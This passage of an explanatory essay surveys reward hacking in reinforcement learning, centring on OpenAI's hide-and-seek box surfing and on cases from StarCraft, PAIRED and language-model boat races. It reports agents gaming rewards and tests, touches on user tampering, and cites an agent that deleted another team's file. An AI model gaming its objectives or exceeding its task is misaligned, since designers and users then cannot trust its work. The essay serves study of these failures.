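# How Agents Trained Together Exploit Their Rewards and Environments, and What This Implies for Systems That Act on People

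## Background: rewards, environments and agents that learn together

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores later. Researchers have used this method to build champion Go and chess programs, to control plasma in fusion reactors and to improve language models at mathematics and coding. Its well-known weakness is that the program gets better at whatever raises the score, which may not be what its designers intended. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them, and many of the surprises come from this gap between what the score rewards and what the designers intended. The gap takes a different form when several programs learn together, because each keeps changing the problem that the others face.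 It takes another form when a program acts on a person.

### The reinforcement learning loop

The standard vocabulary appears in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. An *agent* is the program that learns and chooses. The *environment* is everything outside it. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, some description of the environment's current state, and picks an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, always a single number, and the next observation. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In most current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

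Sutton and Barto give the small example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. It observes only whether its battery is high or low. On a low battery, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or drive home to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can. If the battery dies during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, which then receives a reward of −3 and starts again with a full battery.

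The agent's training aims at the *return*, the total reward over time, and not at the next reward alone. Where a task has a natural end, as a game does, one run from start to finish is an *episode* and the return is a plain sum:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

A robot that finds a can, finds another and then drains its battery has a return of 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. For tasks without a natural end, designers usually make later rewards count less by multiplying a reward that comes k steps after the first by γᵏ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the same run has a return of 1 + 0.9 − (3 × 0.81) = −0.53. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead.

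Suppose the designers had forgotten the penalty for a rescue and scored it as zero. Driving home would earn nothing and leave the robot with a full battery. Searching on a low battery would bring in cans if the robot didn't run flat, and if it did, a rescue would leave it with the same full battery. Under the best policy, the robot would therefore never drive home, and the office staff would end up recharging it. The training would have worked perfectly well, but the designers would have left something they cared about out of the reward.

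### What designers want and what they write down

The *intended objective* is what the designers wanted, as distinct from the reward they wrote. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding only the final goal to keep the reward aligned with that objective. For example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning but not for capturing pieces, since it might otherwise learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

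This advice is often hard to follow. Dharna and colleagues point out that final success may come so rarely that the agent has nothing to learn from, and that some aims, such as a suitably polite tone, are hard to define precisely. So designers reward a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that usually correlates with what they want.

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a well-known case of a proxy going wrong. They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The team used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

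The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over three targets and timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

Language models can also learn to exploit the rewards in a race game, even though they have read a great deal about races. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models of between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on a toy boat race, played on a small grid with a circular track. The models were trained on visible points, earned by stepping onto an arrow tile in the right direction. A second score, hidden from the models, measured what the designers cared about. Before training,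 the models did badly on both scores. Afterwards, the two largest collected about 22 points by stepping on and off a single arrow tile. Their hidden score ended near zero, compared with about 50 for full laps.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, drove proper laps without being trained on the task or told the goal. Its hidden score was 48, but its visible score was only 24, hardly more than the smaller models earned by shuffling back and forth, so the written reward barely differs between racing and looping. Çağatan and Zhao's explanation is that capable models infer the task from the structure of the grid, which means the good behaviour depends on something the reward does not supply. Explicitly telling a sister model to complete laps only raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, less than half of what the larger reasoning model reached without the instruction.

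### Exploiting the score and exploiting the environment

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way that defeats the intended objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of a task without achieving the intended outcome. Many writers treat the two terms as synonyms, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what a model learns in training and "specification gaming" for what it does in deployment.

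The same search can find both loopholes and brilliant moves. Krakovna and colleagues place both on one spectrum. A robot that flips a Lego block over instead of stacking it is at one end, and Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, is at the other. Observers at first took Move 37 for a mistake. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to tell such solutions apart, and the difference depends on whether the designers are pleased with the result.

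Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In *exploiting the score*, the reward is badly designed, so the wrong behaviour earns it, as happened in the lagoon. In *exploiting the environment*, the reward is reasonable, but the simulator or setting allows an unintended way to earn it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Designers normally fix an exploited score by changing what earns reward, and an exploited environment by correcting the bug or enforcing an unstated rule.

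A similar division appears in language model training. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes between models that interfere with the check, for instance by overwriting the tests for their code, and models whose answers pass because the check is too lenient.

The line between exploiting a reward and exploiting an environment is blurry because the two together define the task, and a designer can often fix the same flaw in either one. OpenAI could have stopped rewarding the boat for targets it had already hit, or it could have removed the lagoon. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have circled forever on a slightly different track. They also describe agents trained to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, which learned to run out of the zone where the training software controlled them. The game's own program, which was fairly competent, then fought for them.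 The researchers changed the boundary logic, so the case counts as an exploited environment. If the researchers had subtracted points for leaving the zone instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classified it as an exploited reward. Because the label depends partly on which fix someone chose, a count of the cases in each category would not mean much.

The exploited scores are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who put forward the core idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. In its popular form, the law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that, across a wide range of environments and rewards, optimizing an imperfect proxy past a critical point often makes performance on the true objective worse. So a proxy can look sound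 for much of a training run and fail later.

Krakovna and colleagues add that correct specification may matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. A stronger model does not necessarily cheat more, however. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, which ran leading models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, among the most capable models available, gamed the task in 0.8 percent of scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 percent. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. These rates describe how finished models behave on a particular set of tasks, not how many loopholes the developers found and closed during training.

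### Self-play and the autocurriculum

The boat's environment did not change in response to what the boat learned, so once circling in the lagoon brought the most reward, the boat had no reason to leave. A rival that learned to block the lagoon would have made the boat search for a better policy again.

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, use a board game to illustrate how a second player can make a task difficult without a richer board. In their example, a solitary player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and after that there is nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

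In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. This keeps the opposition at about the right strength, and the agent learns to exploit its own mistakes and then has to correct them. TD-Gammon, the first program to play backgammon competitively with human experts, learned this way, and AlphaGo also relied on self-play.

The general pattern is called an *autocurriculum*, a sequence of new challenges that learning agents create for each other as they adapt. One agent finds a strategy that beats its current opponents. The opponents' old policies now earn less reward, even though the rules and the reward function haven't changed, so training moves them towards new policies. Those policies then make the first agent's strategy less effective. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". Each agent does whatever currently earns the most reward, and it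 ends up in unfamiliar situations because what earns the most keeps changing. Cooperation can have a similar effect. If a group prevents overuse of a shared resource by punishing offenders, it has a new problem of deciding who will give up reward to punish them.

Their paper is a manifesto that argues from evolutionary biology and earlier experiments, several of them their own, and it acknowledges where the process stalls. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, the agents can cycle through the same few strategies forever. In a game with few possible strategies, they tend to settle into an equilibrium. Agents can also forget how to beat opponents from earlier in training, which lets long-abandoned tricks come back. Successful self-play systems therefore usually train against a large and varied set of older policies as well as the latest one.

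When agents learn together, their opponents keep changing while the simulator stays the same. This matters for reward hacking because a quirk in the physics that is useless against current opponents may be decisive against later ones, so the agents have reason to try parts of the simulator that a lone agent could ignore. The best-known case is OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, reported in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019).

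### When the environment includes people

Engineers use the word "controller" for what Sutton and Barto call an agent. A *controller that acts on people* is an automated system whose actions change what people see, pay, choose or believe, and whose score depends on how those people respond. Examples include a video recommender scored on minutes watched, pricing software that sets rents and is scored on revenue, and a chatbot whose training rewards it for answers that users rate highly.

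Systems that act on people fit the standard definitions of reinforcement learning. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* assigns anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily to the environment, so viewers, tenants and users are part of the environment. By the same rule, the reward calculation is outside the agent's control, because it defines the task. But Krakovna and colleagues observe that a real-world objective is always stored somewhere physical, such as a computer's memory or a person's head, where an agent may be able to alter it. They imagine a traffic system that aims to satisfy its users. It could earn as much reward by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach as by giving good directions. Increasing the reward by changing users' preferences or beliefs, instead of serving the users, is called *user tampering*.

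The traffic system is hypothetical, and the lagoon and sliding robot examples are real but harmed nobody. Krakovna and colleagues suggest one reason that exploits found in simulators still matter for controllers that act on people. They trace the problem behind a simulator bug to a false assumption that the designer never noticed making, and designers make such assumptions about roads, markets and people too. Pricing programs that react to each other's prices could even create an autocurriculum that affects customers.

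There are also reasons for doubt. An agent in a simulator can fail many times with little harm and start afresh each time, but a company can't reset its customers, who may notice what is going on, complain or leave. Much also depends on how a system learns. If a recommender is rewarded only for the next click, which amounts to setting γ to 0, it gets no credit for shifting a viewer's tastes over the following month, even if its recommendations do shift them. If the reward includes that month's viewing, the recommender does get credit, and it can increase its reward by learning how to shift those tastes.

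## The hide-and-seek experiment

Bowen Baker and six colleagues at OpenAI built a game of hide-and-seek to test whether competition alone could teach agents to use tools. Earlier experiments on tool use had rewarded agents for handling the tools. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, posted in September 2019 and published at a conference in 2020, the agents' reward depends only on who can see whom, not on how they use boxes or ramps. The agents still learned to build shelters out of boxes, but they also learned several tricks that their designers did not want. The same reward and training method produced both, so the experiment is useful for examining what separates a clever solution from an exploit.

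### The game and its reward

Each game takes place in a simulated arena with randomly placed walls and rooms. The arena contains one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of which are elongated. The MuJoCo physics engine calculates how everything moves and collides.

The agents are spheres that move by applying a force to themselves. They can also turn, grab the closest object in front of them, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees objects and other agents within a 135-degree cone in front of it if nothing blocks the view. A ring of 30 range sensors measures the distance to whatever is around it.

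Rewards go to whole teams. At each scored step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps, but the first 40 percent is a preparation phase, during which the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything. This gives the largest possible return:

240 × 0.4 = 96 preparation steps

240 − 96 = 144 scored steps

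144 × 1 = 144

If a seeker can see a hider for 44 of the scored steps, the hiders' return drops to 100 − 44 = 56 and the seekers' return is −56. Because one team's gain is always the other's loss, any improvement by one team gives the other something to learn.

These sums are undiscounted. In training, Baker and colleagues used a discount rate γ of 0.998, which makes a perfect game worth about 103 at the first step. The discount rate matters because the hiders build before any reward arrives. The first scored step comes 96 steps into the game, so its reward counts for 0.998⁹⁶, or about 0.83, of its full value. If γ had been 0.9, it would have counted for about 0.00004, and the hiders would have had almost no reason to use the preparation phase.

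Another rule was meant to keep the agents in the arena. An agent that left an 18-metre square received a reward of −10, which cancelled the reward from ten steps of successful hiding.

### Six stages of strategy

The agents trained by self-play, with hiders and seekers sharing one neural network. Baker and colleagues identified six stages of strategy, each a response to the one before. They averaged their measurements over three training runs.

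At first the agents moved more or less at random. The hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and penalized for being seen, so they learned to run away, and the seekers learned to chase them.

After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters. During the preparation phase, they pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them in place. Once inside a closed shelter, a hider no longer had to keep running to stay out of view for 144 steps. The seekers could not unlock the boxes, so chasing the hiders no longer worked.

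The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to use ramps. A seeker would drag a ramp to the shelter, run up it and jump in. Moving a ramp earns no reward in itself, and neither does climbing one in the wrong place. Baker and colleagues say tool use is hard to discover because only a very specific set of actions increases the reward.

After 10 million more games, the hiders learned to respond by dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from the shelter, and locking them there. They had already learned to drag and lock boxes, which may be why this took so little time. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler arena where ramps could not be locked. There, the hiders pulled the ramp into their room and then blocked the doorways with boxes.

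The team thought the contest would end here, but after about 380 million games in total, the seekers started "box surfing". A seeker pulled a box up to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp and got onto the box. It then grabbed the box and propelled itself and the box across the arena to the shelter. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, and riding on one let a seeker look over walls.

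Surfing would have been of little use earlier in training, when the seekers could get in more simply by dragging a ramp to the shelter. The hiders' defence closed that route but left the ramps at the edge of the arena, where a seeker could still climb them. Surfing then became much more useful because it let a seeker travel from a ramp to the shelter on top of a box.

The hiders responded by locking every box and both ramps before building their shelter. According to Quanta Magazine, this happened after 458 million games. The defence only partly worked. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered it, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Compared with a lone hider, teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes during the preparation phase, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

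The reward was a poor guide to these changes because it can stay level when both teams improve together, even if their behaviour changes completely. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many ended up locked. Surfing appeared in these measurements only as a slight increase in box movement after the preparation phase, which someone who hadn't watched any games could easily have missed.

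### The unintended behaviours and their repairs

Surfing was one of several behaviours the designers had not planned for. OpenAI wrote in its blog post about the experiment that agents quite often find an unintended way to exploit an environment or its physics engine. The post illustrated this with four short videos, and the trade news site Packt Hub reproduced their captions.

One video showed hiders running away forever. In an arena with no boundary, a hider could pick up a box, hold it between itself and the seekers, and keep running. It had a head start of 96 steps, and if the box blocked the seekers' view for the rest of the game, it earned the full reward of 144, as much as it could earn in the best shelter. The designers had assumed that players would stay in the playground but had not written that into the game, so the hiders could do this without exploiting the physics engine.

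The published accounts disagree about how common this was. According to OpenAI's caption, hiders learned it "in rare cases" when there was no penalty for leaving. In their 2026 retelling, Dharna and colleagues write that the early arena stretched out forever and that the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it, and "would always win". Both accounts could be true if the caption refers to how often hiders learned the strategy and the retelling to how well it worked once they had. Still, a reader of the retelling would conclude that this was the normal outcome. The caption is better evidence on frequency because the people who ran the experiment wrote it at the time.

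The accounts also differ on the fix. OpenAI mentioned only the penalty for leaving. Dharna and colleagues say that the designers added outer walls and then the penalty, "presumably" as a backup in case the agents got past the walls. Dharna and colleagues could have classified the case under faulty rewards, but they chose faulty environments because the designers had changed both the reward and the environment.

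Hiders also learned to remove ramps from the arena. Thor Benson (2019) reported in the news site Inverse that they pushed ramps through the outside walls at certain angles, and Dharna and colleagues add that they did this in a corner of the play area. This was a real fault in the simulation, since a solid ramp should not pass through a solid wall. The trick works better than locking a ramp at the edge, because a seeker can still climb a locked ramp but can't use one outside the arena to climb or surf. In the simpler arena, Baker and colleagues gave both teams a negative reward for taking an object outside, which would discourage this trick without correcting the physics. In the main arena, the penalty they describe applies to agents that leave, not to objects.

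Seekers could also exploit ramps by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, which launched them into the air. Packt Hub's copy of the caption gives neither a cause nor a fix, but the advantage is clear, because a seeker that can fly over a wall doesn't need to get the ramp right up to the shelter.

Surfing is the most famous of the four, and many accounts give the wrong cause. OpenAI said on Twitter that the agents used tools "to break our simulated physics", and the technology site The Sociable reprinted the announcement. Dharna and colleagues call surfing a bug in the physics simulator, although they also quote OpenAI's explanation, which gives a different cause. The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019) comes closer by calling it "an unintended feature of the game world".

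Surfing is possible because of the way agents move. A person has to push against the ground to go forward, but the designers of hide-and-seek let an agent apply a force directly to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. Grabbing an object attaches the agent to it, so when an agent on top of a box grabs the box and pushes itself forward, the two move together. A rule that agents can push themselves only while standing on the ground would have stopped surfing. A more accurate physics engine would not have, because MuJoCo already calculated the result of the force correctly. OpenAI did not change the movement rule in the runs it published, so the only defence against surfing came from the hiders.

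### Does surfing differ from building a shelter?

The reward and training method were the same for surfing and shelter building. Both behaviours earned the team that used them +1 a step, and OpenAI didn't reward either team for touching a box. This case seems to fit well with Krakovna and colleagues' view that the difference between an exploit and an ingenious solution is whether the designers are pleased.

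But the designers' approval is an inconsistent guide. Baker and colleagues count surfing among the six stages of emergent strategy that are their paper's main result, yet their closing discussion lists it among "unwanted behaviors" that future environments should avoid. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing to happen, "but it was exciting when it did." In Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*, he also welcomed glitches such as the ramp-removal trick as a sign that AI might one day solve problems that people can't.

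Surprise is no better a test. Surfing surprised the team, unlike the first four stages, but so did a strategy that the team praised. In one variant of the game, Baker and colleagues scattered 50 pieces of food around the middle of the arena and rewarded two seekers for collecting them. Three hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers, who could not move during the preparation phase, into a corner and walled them in with boxes. While two hiders pushed, the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the trap without getting in the others' way. Baker and colleagues called the strategy "extremely efficient and effective".

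This variant also penalized hiders that came too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. When the researchers extended the penalty to the whole game, the hiders still trapped the seekers by staying near the middle and using a long box to push them into the corner. The strategy then required twice as much training.

It is more useful to ask whether a behaviour would work outside the simulator, which does not depend on whether anyone approves of it. A shelter of heavy boxes would hide people in a real yard, but surfing would fail because a person standing on a crate cannot drag it along by pulling on it. Pushing ramps through walls would also fail. The difference matters because the experiment was meant to produce skills grounded in the physical world.

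A child with a large board and an endless field could run away with the board, as the agents did with a box, but other children would call it cheating. Most would also call it cheating if the hiders shut the seeker in a corner during the count. Both strategies are physically possible, but they break rules that people who play hide-and-seek take for granted. Dharna and colleagues describe the designers as wanting strategies like those a human might try, without any exploiting of flaws in the physics engine. A behaviour can satisfy one of these two aims while violating the other.

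Apart from the designers' approval, surfing differs from shelter building because it depends on a force that does not exist in the real world. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the agents are for. In a video game, surfing would be a legitimate technique, and it achieves the game's stated goal because the seekers find the hiders. But it defeats the larger aim of teaching skills that would work on real objects, an aim the reward did not include.

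### How scale and randomness affected the stages

The later strategies appeared only after a great deal of training. The standard network was small by today's standards, with 1.6 million adjustable parameters. It took 34 hours and 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion simulated steps, to learn the ramp defence. The full run came to nearly 500 million games. Baker told Benson it took five days, with around 4,000 games running at once.

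Batch size, the amount of experience used for each update to the network, also mattered. The standard batch contained 64,000 chunks of play, each ten steps long. With batches of 32,000, the agents still learned the ramp defence after a similar number of games, though it took more hours. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, OpenAI found that they did not learn it within the number of games allowed.

To help the agents learn, Baker and colleagues also trained a network that predicted future reward and could see the whole arena, including everything hidden from the agents. The finished agents did not use this network to choose their actions. When the network could see only what the agents saw, training with the same amount of computing did not progress beyond the seekers' use of ramps.

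Variety in the arena mattered too. Baker and colleagues removed sources of randomness step by step and counted how many of the six stages still appeared:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
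| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

Removing the walls made the biggest difference. With random walls, a single hider and a single seeker went through all six stages, even with a fixed set of boxes. Without walls, only the larger teams got as far as the ramp defence. In most one-against-one games without walls, the hiders never built a proper shelter and instead ran around holding boxes as shields. This may be because existing walls leave hiders less to build, although Baker and colleagues do not test that explanation.

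Someone checking an environment for exploits can miss one because the agents haven't learned to use it. Surfing appeared only in the settings that produced all six stages. If OpenAI had used small batches, left out the walls or stopped after 300 million games, it would have seen no surfing and might have concluded that the movement rule was harmless, even though the seekers could still have exploited it.

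### Comparison with curiosity-driven agents

Competition isn't the only way to get agents to explore. Another is to reward them for novelty, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. Baker and colleagues tried a simple version in the same kind of arena, without the game. The agent received a reward for each state it reached, and the reward shrank as it returned to that state:

reward = 0.1 / √N

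Here N is the number of times the agent has visited the state. The agent earns 0.1 on its first visit to a state, 0.05 on its fourth and 0.01 on its hundredth, so it does best by continually reaching unfamiliar states.

The outcome depended heavily on what counted as a state. When only the positions of the boxes counted, a single agent moved around a lot and pushed the boxes to many places. When their rotation and speed counted as well, it moved them much less. Box movement fell again when there were one to three agents and the state included everything a hide-and-seek agent can observe. That setting has so many possible states that an agent can find new ones without doing anything interesting. A more advanced method, random network distillation, did slightly better. It trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network and rewards the agent when the prediction is poor, which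 tends to happen in unfamiliar situations.

Baker and colleagues conclude that novelty rewards need a person to choose which features of a complicated world are worth exploring, while competition doesn't. The experiment gives this some support, since the agents rewarded for novelty pushed boxes around without building anything recognizable. But the amount that boxes move is a crude measure of skill, and a hider that locks every box where it stands would score badly on it. Baker and colleagues also made many choices of their own when they designed hide-and-seek. They supplied ramps that fitted the walls, locks that the other team couldn't open and a preparation phase in which to build.

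### Whether the skills carried over

To see what the agents had learned more generally, Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and controls. They trained and compared three groups of networks on each task, one already trained on hide-and-seek, one already trained on novelty rewards, and one starting from scratch.

- *Object counting*: the agent watches six boxes disappear behind walls to the left or right, and a small added network has to predict how many went each way.
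- *Lock and return*: the agent finds a box in a set of six rooms, locks it and goes back to where it started.
- *Sequential lock*: the agent locks four boxes in an order that it has to discover, using ramps to get from room to room.
- *Construction from blueprint*: the agent places boxes on marked sites.
- *Shelter construction*: the agent builds a shelter around a cylinder.

The hide-and-seek networks did slightly better than both alternatives on lock and return, sequential lock and construction from blueprint. On object counting, they did slightly worse than the networks trained on novelty. On shelter construction, they reached the same final reward as networks trained from scratch but learned a little more slowly, even though they had spent hundreds of millions of games around shelters.

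Baker and colleagues think that the agents' skills were too entangled with the game to be reused separately. Tests of networks saved at different stages of training support this. On lock and return, a network from the last stage did 20 percent better than one from the first, so memory and navigation seem to have improved during training. On the two building tasks, a network saved before any tool use had emerged did about as well as later ones. The researchers ran most of these comparisons only three times each, so the small differences are weak evidence.

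The agents coped much better with small changes to the game itself. When Baker and colleagues increased the number of hiders from three to as many as six, or added one or two ramps, the hiders' reward declined only gradually. In Quanta Magazine, Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such work produces agents for one niche or agents that can deal with situations they have never met. On this evidence, hide-and-seek produced agents for a niche. Another outside expert, Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss company Nnaisense, doubted that the experiment was much of an advance after earlier successes in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

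The poor transfer is mildly reassuring about any particular reward hack. An agent that couldn't reuse its building skills on a similar task is unlikely to use box surfing in a warehouse. But the training process would search a new environment for weaknesses just as thoroughly as it searched this one.

### A rerun with pretrained agents

The 2019 agents started with no knowledge of boxes, ramps or hiding. In *AgentGarten*, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) returned to hide-and-seek with agents based on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that had already learned a great deal about objects and tools from its training data.

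They also changed the game so that one hider prepares the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Each agent sees the arena only as video from its own point of view, which a neural network generates from the simulator's geometry. The agents have no access to the coordinates that the 2019 agents used. To act, each agent writes short Python programs that move it around and handle objects.

The agents also improve differently from the 2019 network, which reinforcement learning adjusted after every batch of games. Here, the agents play rounds of five games. After each round, the hider and the seeker separately review their own programs and what they saw, and each writes lessons in a "playbook" of short notes that may include code. They start the next round from these notes.

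The hiders built shelters by round 4, after at most 20 games, and the seekers used a ramp to climb over walls by round 10, after at most 50. The 2019 agents took about 25 million and 100 million games. Chi and colleagues warn against dividing one set of numbers by the other, because the 2019 agents had to discover what ramps are for, whereas GPT-6 Astra only had to work out how to use one through an unfamiliar camera and set of controls. In one game, a seeker jumped from a ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

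The account of the run includes neither a ramp defence nor surfing. There are several possible reasons, and the experiment can't separate them. Surfing took 380 million games to appear in 2019, and this run had only a few dozen. A model with prior knowledge of how crates behave may never try riding one across a room, or the new controls may not allow it. The hider also has to finish its work before the seeker starts, so it can't react during a game. A longer run with the original movement rule would be more informative. If an agent did learn to surf, the trick might be easier to catch than in 2019, because the playbook would probably describe it in plain English.

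Chi and colleagues used the same method in four other simulated worlds, where each agent starts with a file explaining its task. In one, two agents drive cars across a narrow bridge, and their files include the warning that "repeated goal visits cannot farm score". The files for herding sheep and moving rocks contain similar warnings. Agents in all four worlds see no score until the end.

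## Case reports: exploited scores and simulators in other training runs

Hide-and-seek was one experiment by one team in one simulator. Other researchers have described similar exploits in StarCraft battles, a dungeon game, an electronic circuit and a fusion reactor. Most of their reports are much less detailed than OpenAI's. They explain what earned the reward and what the agent did to get it, but rarely include training curves or repeated runs, and some were published years after the event. They add breadth because they come from many laboratories and cover several kinds of learning algorithm.

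### Two exploits in StarCraft

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turns small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II into a test of cooperation. A separate learning agent controls each soldier on one side and sees only what is near that soldier. The game's built-in program controls the enemy using hand-written rules. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the learning agents.

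The aim is to win the battle, but the default reward also counts progress. The whole team earns a point for each point of damage to the enemy. *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) reports that each kill adds 10 points and winning adds 200. According to *SMAClite* (2023), the software then divides the total by the sum of all the enemy's health and shield points and the possible bonuses, and multiplies the result by 20, so a perfect battle should score 20.

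The rule overlooks the Protoss, an alien race in the game whose shields grow back if nobody hits them for a while. Suppose a team faces five Protoss soldiers, each with 100 health points and 50 shield points:

(5 × 150) + (5 × 10) + 200 = 1,000 points available

20 / 1,000 = 0.02 reward per point

50 × 0.02 = 1 for shooting off a shield that has grown back

200 × 0.02 = 4 for winning

Before discounting, shooting off four regrown shields earns as much as the bonus for winning, and the team can still win afterwards. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that trained teams exploited this by repeatedly sparing Protoss soldiers they could have killed, letting their shields recover and attacking again.

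Samvelyan does not say how the researchers noticed the exploit. Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers later patched it, but do not say what they changed. In 2023, *SMAClite* still noted that a team's total reward could exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate, so the reward it describes could still be earned by damaging the same shield twice. This flaw may matter less than it seems, since Samvelyan and colleagues compare training methods by the share of battles won, not by reward. A team that farms shields until time runs out does badly on that measure, but the measure does not distinguish a team that farms for a while and then wins from any other winning team.

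The second exploit is the hand-off mentioned earlier, in which agents ran out of the controlled zone and left the fighting to the game's own program. It appeared when the researchers trained agents without rewarding progress. In the version that Samvelyan and colleagues published, this setting gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, recalled that rewards went up and everyone thought the training was working until they watched the battles. Win rates could not have exposed the exploit, because the agents' side did win the battles.

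Besides changing the boundary, the researchers removed a milder form of the same help, as their 2019 paper describes. In the ordinary game, an idle soldier shoots back without orders when attacked. The researchers replaced the learning side's soldiers with copies that do not shoot back automatically, so that the agents would have to discover tactics themselves.

In this environment, rewarding progress led to shield farming, and rewarding only victory led agents to hand over the battle. The enemy followed fixed rules and could not learn to counter either exploit, so the researchers had to intervene. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, the hiders learned to partly counter the seekers' exploit by locking up the boxes.

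### A level generator that favoured one player

Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED in 2020 to train agents that can cope with unfamiliar environments. The method trains three agents at once. One generates game levels, and the other two play them. The *protagonist* is the player that the designers want to improve. The *antagonist* serves as a stand-in for an ideal player, which the designers don't have. The reward depends on the gap between the two players' returns:

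gap = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The generator and the antagonist learn to widen the gap between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's, and the protagonist learns to close it. If the antagonist earns 80 on a level and the protagonist earns 50, the gap is 30. The gap is zero on an impossible level, where both score 0, and might also be zero on a trivial one, where both could score 100. The generator should therefore produce levels that a good player can manage but the protagonist can't yet, which are the levels most worth practising on.

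This reasoning assumes that both players face the same difficulties. Dennis and colleagues also tried PAIRED on a simulated robot, with the generator changing the resistance of a joint while the robot moved. Dharna and colleagues report that training failed. The generator appeared to distinguish between the players, and applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist. If the antagonist earns 100 and the protagonist 0, the gap is 100, even though the protagonist has had no useful practice.

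The researchers never fully established how the generator told the players apart. The two may have started to move differently, so that the robot's position indicated which one was in control. The antagonist may also have learned to return to positions that the generator could recognize.

Dharna and colleagues call this collusion, but that word fits only if the antagonist took part. The generator could have favoured the antagonist without its help, since both are rewarded for the same gap. One way to test this explanation would be to choose the forces before either player starts, so that the generator could not adjust them to the player. Dharna and colleagues mention neither such a test nor a fix.

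### Three cases with a single agent

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is extremely hard for learning agents. They win so rarely that researchers usually reward the game's score instead of victory. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters there.

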